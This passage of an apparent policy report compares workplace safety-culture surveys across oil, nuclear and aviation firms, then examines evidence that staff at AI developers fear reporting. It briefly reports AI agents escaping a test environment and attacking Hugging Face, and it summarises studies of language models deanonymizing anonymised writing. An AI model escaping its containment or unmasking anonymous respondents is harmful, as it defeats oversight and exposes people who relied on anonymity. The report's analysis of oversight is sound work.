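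Randomised response doesn't reach people who never open the survey, though it might persuade some of them that answering is safe. It requires staff to believe that a strange coin-toss procedure protects them, and those who distrust their employer most may suspect a trick. It also can't be used for written comments, which often explain what people fear.

### Anonymity and written comments

Most surveys rely on a simpler promise, that nobody will connect the answers with names. But the people running a survey often know who has replied. In the nuclear study, the survey administrator emailed a link to selected staff and sent reminders to those who had not responded. An employee who receives such a reminder may wonder whether anyone can also see their answers, even though the reminder doesn't mean that anyone can.

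A more practical risk is that answers to background questions could help managers identify respondents. Aviation Week wrote that Boeing seemed to be compiling its 2022 results by location and job function. A reader commented that the company was "looking to identify who is reporting the interference". The breakdown could have an innocent explanation, since a company needs to know where a problem is before it can fix it. But if 1,000 people are divided among ten locations and ten jobs, the average group has ten members. At a response rate of 71%, about seven of them would answer, and a manager who sees one complaint among seven may think he knows whose it is.

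Written comments can identify people even without background questions, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have made such identification cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) drew profiles from the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, removed direct identifiers, and gave the profiles to a model with web access. The model correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

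The researchers also tried partly redacted interviews in which scientists described how they used AI. The model named 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, as far as the researchers could verify by hand. They point out that models mostly use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but nobody needs to spend hours on each person.

Removing names is a weak defence against identification. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested models on 822 artificial interviews built from public facts about real people, so the researchers knew the correct identities. The five best of the 15 model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. The researchers then masked names and similar details in a sample of the interviews whose subjects had been identified. In 85% of these, at least one model still identified the subject. Substituting plausible false details worked better,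 halving average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

These figures probably exaggerate the risk that someone who writes a sentence in a staff survey will be identified. The artificial interviews are about 800 words each and describe people with a public presence. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%, though they had no list of names and so couldn't know how many they missed. Lermen and colleagues warn that their Hacker News users were easier to identify than most, because those users had openly linked their accounts to their real names. The Transocean worker who wrote about being terrified of getting fired for dropping something gave almost no detail that a web search could use.

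An employer, however, only has to search among its own staff, and it may have years of their emails and internal messages to compare with the comment. Lermen and colleagues note that matching gets easier when there are fewer candidates and when the right person is certain to be among them, and both conditions hold in a staff survey. Neither paper tested this situation, so it is unclear how often a model could identify the author of a short comment from among, say, 79 people. A supervisor on a rig could sometimes have guessed the author without software, from a nickname or a reference to last Tuesday's shift.

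Leaving out comments would remove this risk along with much of the survey's value. The comments showed that Transocean's crew feared punishment for dropped objects, and that Boeing's staff felt pressure from managers senior to their own. One compromise is to report only themes, as Boeing's slides did, and keep the original comments from managers. A theme such as "schedule pressure" is unlikely to expose anyone, but it is less useful than an account of who demanded what and when. Staff must also believe that managers will never see the originals, because those who doubt it can protect themselves by leaving the comment box blank.

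## Surveys read by people outside the company

Anonymity may persuade frightened staff to answer a survey, but it doesn't make managers act on the answers. Transocean's survey was confidential, so until it leaked, hardly anyone outside the company could press managers to act on the results. Outsiders did read the results of surveys at a nuclear plant in Connecticut, at BP's American refineries and across Norway's offshore oil industry. These cases suggest what outside readers can add, and whether staff and companies become more guarded when outsiders see the results.

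### The Millstone nuclear plant, 1996 to 1999

The company that ran the three Millstone reactors had known for years that it mistreated staff who raised concerns. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper by the senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists the warnings. In August 1991, an internal task group described a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. In May 1995, a contractor reported that some of the old culture remained, and in January 1996 another internal study repeated many of the same findings. According to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), one common finding was that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns.

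Staff also took their complaints to the NRC, which received an average of 42 allegations a year from the plant. By the end of March 1996 the company had shut down all three reactors, and in June the NRC ruled that none could restart without its commissioners' permission. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry, wrote that the plant's safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation for reporting them. The NRC imposed a fine of $2.1 million, then a record. Repair costs and lost revenue from the idle reactors nearly bankrupted the owner.

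In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. It also had to hire an independent overseer to survey employees and report at least quarterly. The overseer had to send its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not withhold a bad result or ask for changes before the regulator saw it.

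The company proposed a firm called Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved it in 1997 after both sides certified that it was financially independent. The firm drew up 12 attributes of an ideal safety culture and compared the plant with them. It held structured interviews with employees in summer 1997 and February 1998, watched daily work on the site, and checked whether the company's new programmes worked as designed. It presented its results at nine meetings near the plant, all open to the public, between May 1997 and April 1998.

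During this period, the company increased the staff of its employee concerns programme from three or four people to about 25. It also set up a board to review serious disciplinary actions, from written reprimands to dismissals, before managers carried them out, to make sure that none was a reprisal. Such a board would have been useful to Transocean's crew, who trusted their supervisors but feared being fired by the Houston office.

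In April 1998 Little Harbor judged the company's performance acceptable for restarting one reactor. The NRC relied considerably on this judgement, but it had also sent its own teams to evaluate the company and Little Harbor. The commissioners authorised the restart in June, about 20 months after the order.

The interviews were imperfect evidence because the plant could not reopen until the overseer was satisfied, which gave employees who wanted to keep their jobs a reason to say that things were better. The NRC's own inspections reduced this risk, though inspectors also depend on what people will tell them. The oversight also may not have stopped every reprisal. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, mentions possible retaliation against employees in a motor-operated valve programme in summer 1997, after Little Harbor had begun its work. The company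 and Little Harbor both investigated, and the NRC was still considering enforcement in January 1999.

Travers recommended ending the order that month. He cited good survey results and a substantial fall in allegations to the NRC over the previous four to five months. Allegations can fall because things have improved or because staff are more afraid to complain. The fall was better evidence of improvement here because inspectors had also found that the company handled concerns promptly and protected the identities of those who raised them. Diaz (1999), in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, agreed that the company had sustained its improvement with little help from Little Harbor.

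The overseer's contract included an unusual ban on Little Harbor working for the plant's owner for 12 months after the order ended, to discourage it from writing flattering reports in the hope of more business. But the company then asked to keep the firm on for periodic assessments, and Travers had no objection. He thought Little Harbor had been suitably critical, and some local residents and other interested parties wanted it to stay. However, if the regulator will waive the ban for a well-liked consultant, future consultants have a reason to try to be liked. According to NRC staff, Little Harbor's audits and the agency's own inspections both continued after the commissioners lifted the order.

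The company's own studies had been finding since 1991 that Millstone's staff were afraid, so Little Harbor did not have to discover this. Under the order, a regulator also received the findings and could keep the reactors closed until the company responded.

### The Baker Panel on BP's refineries, 2007

BP's case began with the explosion at its Texas City refinery in March 2005. That August the US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent panel on safety at its American refineries. The Board can only make recommendations, so BP could have refused, but it agreed the same day. In October it appointed an 11-member panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The other members included a union official who monitored refinery safety and Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor who specialised in system safety.

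BP paid for the panel, as Transocean paid for the Lloyd's Register review, but the important difference was who controlled the report. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) let BP check its draft for factual errors but kept responsibility for the final text, which was public from the start. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt acknowledged BP's funding but called the work thorough, independent and credible.

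Besides surveying the workforce about process safety and interviewing workers and managers, the panel held public meetings near the refineries, sent technical consultants to inspect them and reviewed documents. It found large differences in trust:

| Refinery | Trust and communication between managers and workers |
|---|---|
| Cherry Point | Very positive, open and trusting |
| Carson | Generally positive |
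| Texas City | Not established, but safety culture appeared to be improving |
| Whiting | Not established, but safety culture appeared to be improving |
| Toledo | Not established |

An average for the five refineries would have hidden this. The panel also named the refineries, so workers, unions and neighbours could see which managers had the most work to do. But trust did not guarantee safety. The panel found serious deviations from safe practice and apparent complacency about process safety risks at every refinery, including Cherry Point.

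The panel could not have directly prevented the Macondo blowout. Its charter covered five refineries, not BP's drilling, and most of the Deepwater Horizon's crew worked for Transocean and other contractors. The panel urged other companies to examine their safety cultures, but it could not require them to do so or require BP to repeat the survey offshore.

Few companies seem to have taken the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of the BP Baker Report*, surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years after the panel reported. Respondents thought the findings applied well beyond Texas City, but indicated that few organisations had used the panel's questionnaire, which was free for anyone to copy. Subscribers to such a list would probably have noticed if many companies had used the questionnaire.

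Three years before Macondo, the panel warned BP that it had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety, which gave it false confidence. Yet executives were still celebrating injury rates on the Deepwater Horizon in April 2010. Although everyone in the industry could read the panel's findings, publication did not make anyone responsible for applying them on a drilling rig.

### Norway's survey of its whole offshore industry

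Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, has surveyed the industry's workers every other year since 2001, without waiting for an accident or a shutdown. The survey is part of a continuing study of risk called RNNP, from the Norwegian for "risk level in Norwegian petroleum activity". The study began in 1999, when the industry was unsure how its recent restructuring had affected safety (Havtil, 2026).

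The consulting firm Safetec ran the thirteenth round for Havtil from 13 October to 23 November 2025. Six weeks was long enough for everyone on a normal rotation to spend time offshore. The survey was open to workers from every employer, and about two thirds of respondents worked for contractors. On a rig like the Deepwater Horizon, it would have reached BP's well site leaders and the contractors watching for kicks, as well as Transocean's crew.

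Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), the main report, gives 6,349 responses and an estimated response rate of 25.7%. Havtil estimated the workforce at about 24,700 full-time jobs by dividing the 43.2 million hours of offshore work that companies reported for 2025 by 1,750, its figure for the hours in a working year. The response rate was 23.0% in 2023 and 25.9% in 2021.

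Five of the survey's statements deal with speaking up. Havtil scores the answers from 1 (most favourable) to 5 (least favourable):

| Statement | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel pressure not to report injuries or other incidents that could spoil the statistics | 2.11 | 2.33 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Reports of accidents or dangerous situations are often dressed up | 2.51 | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.57 |
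| I find it uncomfortable to point out breaches of safety rules | 2.23 | 2.33 | 2.38 | 2.29 |
| Being too concerned about safety is bad for one's career | 1.90 | 2.20 | 2.27 | 2.12 |
| I would rather not discuss safety with my immediate manager | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 1.52 |

Pressure to hide incidents was lower in 2025 than in 2013, but workers were slightly more uncomfortable pointing out breaches and more likely to think that concern about safety could hurt their careers. A single question about fear of reporting would have missed these opposite trends. The averages also make the problem look smaller than it is. In its slides on the 2025 results, Havtil (2026) reports that 28.4% of offshore workers gave unfavourable answers about whether reports are dressed up, and 24.1% did so about pointing out breaches.

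Some of the recent improvement may come from a change in who answered. Workers on mobile rigs gave 29% of the answers in 2023 and 40% in 2025, and they tend to rate safety more favourably than workers on fixed production platforms. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ratings also improved within each group, on 13 of the 39 safety statements among mobile-rig workers and on only three among production-platform workers.

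The low response rate is a more basic problem, since Havtil knows little about the three quarters who did not reply. Havtil suspects that managers are more likely to answer than other workers, and 39% of respondents had some leadership responsibility. Comparisons over time are more reliable than any one year's figures if roughly the same kinds of people answer each round.

Havtil also publishes the answers alongside records of accidents, equipment tests and maintenance, which allows the sort of comparison the U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted at Macondo. In 2025, 40.9% of offshore workers thought that inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe, slightly fewer than in 2023. But the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms had nearly doubled in a year and was the largest reported since 2015, so a reader who saw only the survey would have mistakenly thought maintenance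 was improving.

The public report gives results only for the industry as a whole and for broad groups of workers. Each facility or contractor with at least 25 answers also gets a separate, unpublished report comparing it with similar ones. Under this system, a rig like the Deepwater Horizon would probably have had its own figures on fear, but outsiders could not have seen them.

Havtil also does not force companies to respond to poor scores the way the NRC did at Millstone. It encourages them to use their own results to look for improvements. The risk of serious incidents has fallen over the long term, by Havtil's main indicator, but new equipment, regulation and experience could explain this just as well as the survey. When Havtil announced the 2025 results, it warned the industry against complacency and cited a well control incident that year on the rig Deepsea Bollsta, which could have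 become a major accident.

### American offshore rules after Macondo

The US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which took over offshore safety regulation after the blowout, issued a policy statement on safety culture in June 2013. The statement lists nine characteristics of a good safety culture, one of which is that staff can speak up about dangers to people or the environment without expecting punishment or harassment. That year the Bureau also revised its rules to give workers the authority to stop unsafe work and a way to report unsafe conditions.

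But a worker who lost his job for using them had little legal protection. *Position Statement on CSB Notation Item 2018-02* (Engler, 2017) describes how this gap remained after the disaster. More than 20 federal laws protect people who report dangers in other settings, but the workplace safety agency had told Congress that it had no authority over rigs like the Deepwater Horizon. In July 2010 the House of Representatives voted 315 to 93 for a bill to protect offshore workers, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

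Engler was a member of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which had tried to close the gap in April 2016. The Board recommended that the Department of the Interior, which includes the Bureau, require offshore facilities to have elected safety representatives who could stop work and call in the regulator. It also recommended that the department give workers a way to seek redress for reprisals, including those for reporting near misses.

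The Bureau rejected the recommendation, partly because it thought it probably lacked the legal authority. The Board's own staff agreed with the Bureau about protection from reprisal. They proposed closing the whole recommendation as "Reconsidered/Superseded", arguing that carrying it out would duplicate existing rules and confuse the industry. The Board discussed their proposal in October 2017.

Engler urged his colleagues to vote against closing the recommendation. He accepted that it could have been clearer, and proposed adding a sentence telling the department to ask Congress for any powers it lacked. This was a better answer to the legal problem than closing the recommendation, because the lack of authority was the gap the Board had found. He also pointed out that under existing rules a worker who stopped a job had no right to bring in the regulator if the dispute continued.

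His evidence that fear was still a problem included an explosion on a Gulf platform in November 2012. Investigators found that some workers had been afraid they would be sent home if they kept complaining, and nobody had used the authority to stop work. He also quoted testimony from the widow of Jason Anderson, the Transocean supervisor who had objected openly to BP's order to drill faster. Even so, Anderson had been reluctant to discuss his safety concerns with her from the rig, apparently because he worried about being overheard. "I can't talk about it now," he told her. "The walls are too thin."

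Engler acknowledged that the Board also had evidence of a healthy culture on the Deepwater Horizon. He thought legal protection would be justified even if only a very small share of the crew had been afraid. That standard is sensible for a law, since one frightened worker may be the only person who has seen a danger, but a regulator could not use it to identify which companies had a problem. Engler knew of no survey of non-union American offshore workers about fear of reporting, so the Bureau had set an expectation about fear without a good way to check whether companies met it.

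### Whether outside readers make answers less candid

Giving results to outsiders could make surveys worse. Workers may hide problems if they think bad answers will make their employer lose a licence or a contract, and managers may press them to do so. A company that expects the results to embarrass it may not run a survey at all.

Norway's results are some evidence against the first worry. Workers there know that the regulator will publish the findings, yet about a quarter give unfavourable answers about speaking up. Scores on all five statements about speaking up also got worse between 2013 and 2017, as jobs became less secure. The share of respondents who had seen no downsizing or layoffs in the past year fell from 81% in 2013 to 26% in 2015, and was 31% in 2017. If workers had mainly been trying to protect their employers, they would have had the most reason to give flattering answers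 when jobs were least secure.

This does not show that they were completely candid, since even more might have admitted discomfort in a private survey. A fair test would give the same questionnaire to two random halves of a workforce, telling one half that only the company would see the results and the other that a regulator would too. Comparing surveys from different places is a poor substitute. A 2016 union survey of 700 North Sea workers, which Engler cites, found that 38.5% had at some point been unable to report an incident for fear of victimisation. That is higher than the Norwegian figures, but the question, the country and probably the kind of person who answered differed.

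Frightened workers may also trust an outsider more than their employer. Engler quotes a 2016 National Academies report's warning that workers may hesitate to take part in culture assessments because negative comments could lead to job loss, conflict or no improvement. An outside reader can make improvement more likely by pressing the company to act. It can also help protect workers' jobs, but only if it keeps their names from managers. At Millstone, the overseer had to limit who learned which employee had brought it a safety allegation, but it could not withhold the name from the NRC. An employee who also distrusted the regulator might have preferred to say nothing.

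How the outsider will use the answers probably matters more than whether it reads them. A Norwegian platform doesn't have to close because its crew reports discomfort, whereas Millstone's staff knew that their answers could help keep the plant shut. The more power a reader has to punish the company, the more reason staff and managers have to give it good news, but a reader with no power may be easy to ignore. The NRC addressed this by combining the interviews with its own inspections, which is expensive but makes coached answers less useful.

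The worry that companies will stop surveying their workers is more convincing. Transocean commissioned its survey voluntarily, and three years later an expert witness used the findings against it in court. Any company lawyer who followed the trial could have concluded that it was safer not to survey workers. The Baker Panel tried to reduce this danger by stating that its findings were not intended for use in legal proceedings, but such a statement cannot bind a judge. Confidentiality is not reliable protection either, since Transocean's results had been confidential.

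Companies also have reasons other than disclosure for not asking. Any company could use the Baker Panel's questionnaire privately, but few did. A regulator can avoid this problem by running the survey itself, as Havtil does, so that no company can cancel it. Some companies might then drop their own surveys and lose the chance to ask about hazards specific to their work.

Outsiders need not see every result. In Norway, Havtil publishes industry-wide figures but shares comparisons between facilities only with the companies, which reduces the embarrassment but also the pressure to improve. How much outsiders should see depends partly on how well companies respond to bad news in private. Millstone's managers had several frank internal reports between 1991 and early 1996 but did not fix the problem. They made far more progress in the 20 months after the NRC began reading the results, though by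 then they were also paying for three idle reactors.

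## Evidence of fear of reporting at AI developers, 2024 to 2026

No regulator surveys the staff of AI developers the way Havtil surveys Norway's offshore workers. None of the major developers publishes figures on how well its internal complaints system works, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns. Most of the evidence therefore comes from contracts, open letters, disputed firings and what staff have told journalists. Much of it is about OpenAI, which may have treated its critics worse than other developers did or may just have had more of its disputes reported.

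### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares, which they had already earned by working there. The agreement also required them to keep its existence secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

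After the news site Vox revealed the terms, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents bearing Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former staff that it was releasing them from the promise, unless it had made the same promise to them.

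A threat can keep people quiet without being carried out, and Altman may well be right that OpenAI never carried this one out. The agreement is firmer evidence than most survey answers because its terms were in writing. Its main limitation is that it applied only to people who were leaving, so a researcher who told his manager about a faulty test broke no promise. It affected current staff indirectly, since they could not hear frank criticism from former colleagues, and anyone who hoped to speak out later had to consider what they could lose.

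Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who tried to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Both statements could be true, because an employee who reads an agreement without a lawyer may conclude that it forbids talking to a regulator even if the company didn't intend that.

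### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, they wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks, and that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to protect people who go public after other routes have failed.

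Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Those four evidently thought signing openly carried some risk. But Neel Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind. The difference could come from the companies or just from the people involved. Four anonymous signatures can't show how common the fear was.

Platformer complained that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. Confidentiality obligations may have kept the signers from giving details, or they may not have known of any specific danger. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was important, and that staff could use an anonymous hotline. The hotline only partly met the signers' request, since they also wanted a way to report concerns to people outside the company.

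### Disputed dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had checked a planning document for anything sensitive and then shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He also said OpenAI had made clear that a major reason for his dismissal was his memo to the board criticising the company's security. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

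A similar dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three researchers whom the press named as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had helped investigate a hack by OpenAI's AI agents. In July 2026 the agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

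On 8 October the three researchers published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their concern that OpenAI's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate in ways" that had been part of the job until the previous week. OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that it had. They could be right that they committed no misconduct but wrong about why OpenAI fired them.

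Outsiders don't have the evidence to settle the dispute, and most of OpenAI's staff probably don't either. The firings could therefore frighten colleagues even if OpenAI was right. If the three broke a clear rule, colleagues who know the rule can avoid breaking it. But if colleagues thought the three were doing ordinary work with an outside evaluator, anyone with similar duties has to guess what could get them fired. Transocean's crew had much the same problem when they tried to guess whether the company would treat a dropped wrench as an honest mistake.

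The three are also imperfect sources on how their colleagues felt. They had already left, they were in a dispute with the company, and the colleagues most likely to contact them were those who sympathised. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff before and after the firings would have been much better evidence.

Google has had such disputes too. AIWI says the company tried to have a case thrown out over the alleged wrongful dismissal of an employee who had spoken up about research misconduct, and then settled it. The settlement does not establish that the employee was right, since companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. In a separate set of case studies, AIWI says Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, after executives blocked publication of her work. When she left in 2020, Google said it had accepted her resignation.

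AIWI found that in its six cases with named whistleblowers, insiders had tried internal channels first. This is some evidence against the view that people who go public want attention. But it is weak evidence of how well internal channels usually work, because people whose managers fixed the problem would have had no reason to become whistleblowers.

### The petition, the essay and the Axios report

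In July 2026 staff at AI developers petitioned on slowing AI development. The petition challenged executives, who decide how fast to build. But it is a poor measure of fear, because those who did not sign may have disagreed, not seen it or been afraid. Employees also take a greater risk when they oppose something their chief executive wants, and by the autumn this subject was fairly safe. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down and that Altman had backed the plan.

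David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. He wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. He cited its failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was ensuring that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

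A week later Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, reported Robinson's view that OpenAI's "culture is broken". However, the complaint that Constantin describes is about haste, not fear of reprisal, and staff could object to a launch date without fear and still be overruled every time.

The broadest report was *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story published on 24 November 2026. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Staff at more than one developer felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would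 put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. For example, it said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

Mills reports fear of what the models and the executives might do, rather than fear of reprisal. Her sources' anonymity is weak evidence that they feared reprisal, because people who discuss unreleased products with a journalist are usually breaking a confidentiality agreement and would want anonymity even at a company that welcomed internal criticism. Some of the sources also worked outside the two companies.

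Outsiders had gathered such worries before. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes a co-author of a government-commissioned report who said the level of concern among staff was "difficult to overstate". Both reports suggest that many staff will share worries with an outsider who keeps their names confidential, but neither gives the proportion who would tell their own managers.

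### AIWI's surveys of insiders

AIWI asked insiders more directly about speaking up, interviewing current and former employees and contractors at leading AI companies. A large share did not know of or understand their employer's system for reporting misconduct. AIWI's research also suggested that some suspected a report would achieve nothing or that the system was a trap. One respondent to its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels.

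At least one former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if an employee took part in training on internal reporting. If this is accurate, employees who feared their managers would have reason to avoid learning the procedure. At Boeing, nearly all the surveyed staff understood the reporting process, though some worried about using it. AI developers may therefore have a more basic problem than Boeing did, but "a large share" is too vague for a proper comparison.

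AIWI's findings are useful descriptions of what some insiders fear, but they cannot show how common the fears are, because the campaign page presents quotations instead of percentages. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are also more likely than their colleagues to have something to complain about, and AIWI was using the findings to argue that companies should publish their policies.

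A second survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, could provide better numbers. The university's ethics board approved it, and AIWI was still recruiting respondents in June 2026. The survey is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. AIWI promises not to rank the companies, so that respondents have no reason to make their employer look better or worse.

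Because of this promise, respondents need not name their employer, and an average for six companies could hide large differences between them, as an average for BP's five refineries would have done. AIWI also has to check that respondents are employees without asking for their names. It plans to include trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and to look for inconsistent responses. It also says it will monitor "metadata on survey completion", although the same page promises "no metadata collection". The two statements may be compatible, for example if AIWI records how long an answer took but not where it came from. But a frightened employee might notice the apparent contradiction and close the page.

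People can also be reluctant to act for reasons other than fear. The University of Manchester has announced a study finding that AI engineers know about the ethical risks of their work but that workplace culture prevents them from acting. The researchers plan to test the finding on a larger group. If staff mainly lack time or authority, promising them protection from reprisal would not help much.

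### The Movchan Agency survey

In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a communications firm, published *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), which reported that 82% of "AI workers" had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% cited fear of losing shares.

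A reader can't interpret the 82% without knowing how many people answered, how the agency found them and who counted as an AI worker. Mousicos describes them as people who work directly on the technology. That could include a researcher who trains models at Anthropic or a programmer who adds a chatbot to a bank's website. Far more people do the second kind of work, so they could easily make up most of the sample.

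Suppose 5% of the respondents worked for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The overall result would be 82% if all of them and about 81% of everyone else had kept quiet, but also if none of them and about 86% of everyone else had. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about the developers from the overall result. A larger sample would not help unless the agency reported the answers of the developers' employees separately.

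The question was also very broad. It covered a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so someone who once failed to mention that a sales demonstration exaggerated a product's accuracy could truthfully say yes. Lloyd's Register had made a similar mistake on the Deepwater Horizon by asking about three kinds of error at once. The question also counted people who had stayed silent only once. Mousicos reports that 54% had done so more than once, which is closer to a measure of habit. If that is 54% of the silent group and not of all respondents, it is only 44% of the sample. Likewise, if the agency asked only the silent group for reasons, about a third of all respondents cited blacklisting and about a third cited shares.

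A result like this benefits a communications agency because it attracts press coverage and suggests that companies need help with the way they talk about AI. Mousicos also reports that many respondents would leave for an employer with "a more honest public position", which is close to an advertisement for such help. The reported fears are still plausible, and AIWI's respondents described similar ones. But the survey can't show that staff at AI developers are more frightened than Transocean's crew were, even though 82% is much higher than 54%.

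### Which kinds of reporting the evidence covers

The evidence becomes less uniform when one separates the acts that staff might be afraid of.

| Kind of reporting | Main evidence | Evidence of fear of reprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Error report | Almost none | Unknown |
| Hazard report inside the company | Comments from insiders | Some, from an unknown share of staff |
| Hazard report to outsiders | Exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter, disputed dismissals | Strong for some OpenAI staff |
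| Upward challenge | The petition, Robinson's essay, the Axios report | Limited; staff mainly complain that executives put speed or profit first |

The lack of evidence about error reports matters because Lloyd's Register found fear of reporting errors on the Deepwater Horizon. For example, an engineer at an AI developer might realise that he left a test environment connected to the internet and that an AI agent used the connection. He could report it, or quietly close the connection and hope that nobody checks. No public evidence shows which of these staff usually do.

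This gap exists because people write open letters about their employer's failings but rarely about their own, and journalists have little interest in a mistake that did no harm. Some errors may be harder to hide than a dropped wrench, because computer systems record who changed what. But a researcher who saw a model behave strangely and dismissed it as a glitch might leave no record of that judgement.

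### What staff stand to lose

Transocean's crew were mainly afraid of being fired. Staff at AI developers can be fired too, and Transformer points out that most OpenAI staff can lose their jobs at any time, along with lucrative future payouts. For example, a researcher whose shares are worth $2 million and vest evenly over four years would lose $1.5 million if he were fired after one year, even if he found an equally good job the next day. By comparison, a deckhand earning $80,000 a year would lose $20,000 if he were out of work for three months.

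The larger sum isn't necessarily more frightening to lose, because the researcher already has $500,000 in shares, while the deckhand may not be able to pay his rent. But the value of shares, unlike wages, depends on the company's success. An employee who publicises a danger could therefore reduce the value of his own shares and those of his friends at work, even if no manager punishes him. A survey question about reprisal would not detect that pressure.

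Reputation matters on a rig as well, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A researcher who expects all of them to regard him as a leaker has few other places to do the same work. This fear would depend on the kind of reporting, because another developer might welcome someone who argued with his managers about safety but hesitate to hire someone whose last employer accused him of sharing secrets.

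A safety researcher can lose access to the models he studies, a consequence with no close equivalent for a deckhand. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models far more powerful than those they have released. A researcher whose manager moves him to another project may no longer be able to study such a model anywhere, although his pay and title stay the same. This is the sort of "subtle, indirect" consequence that AIWI's respondent expected. It also leaves one fewer person able to report what the model does.

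### Open critics and silent colleagues

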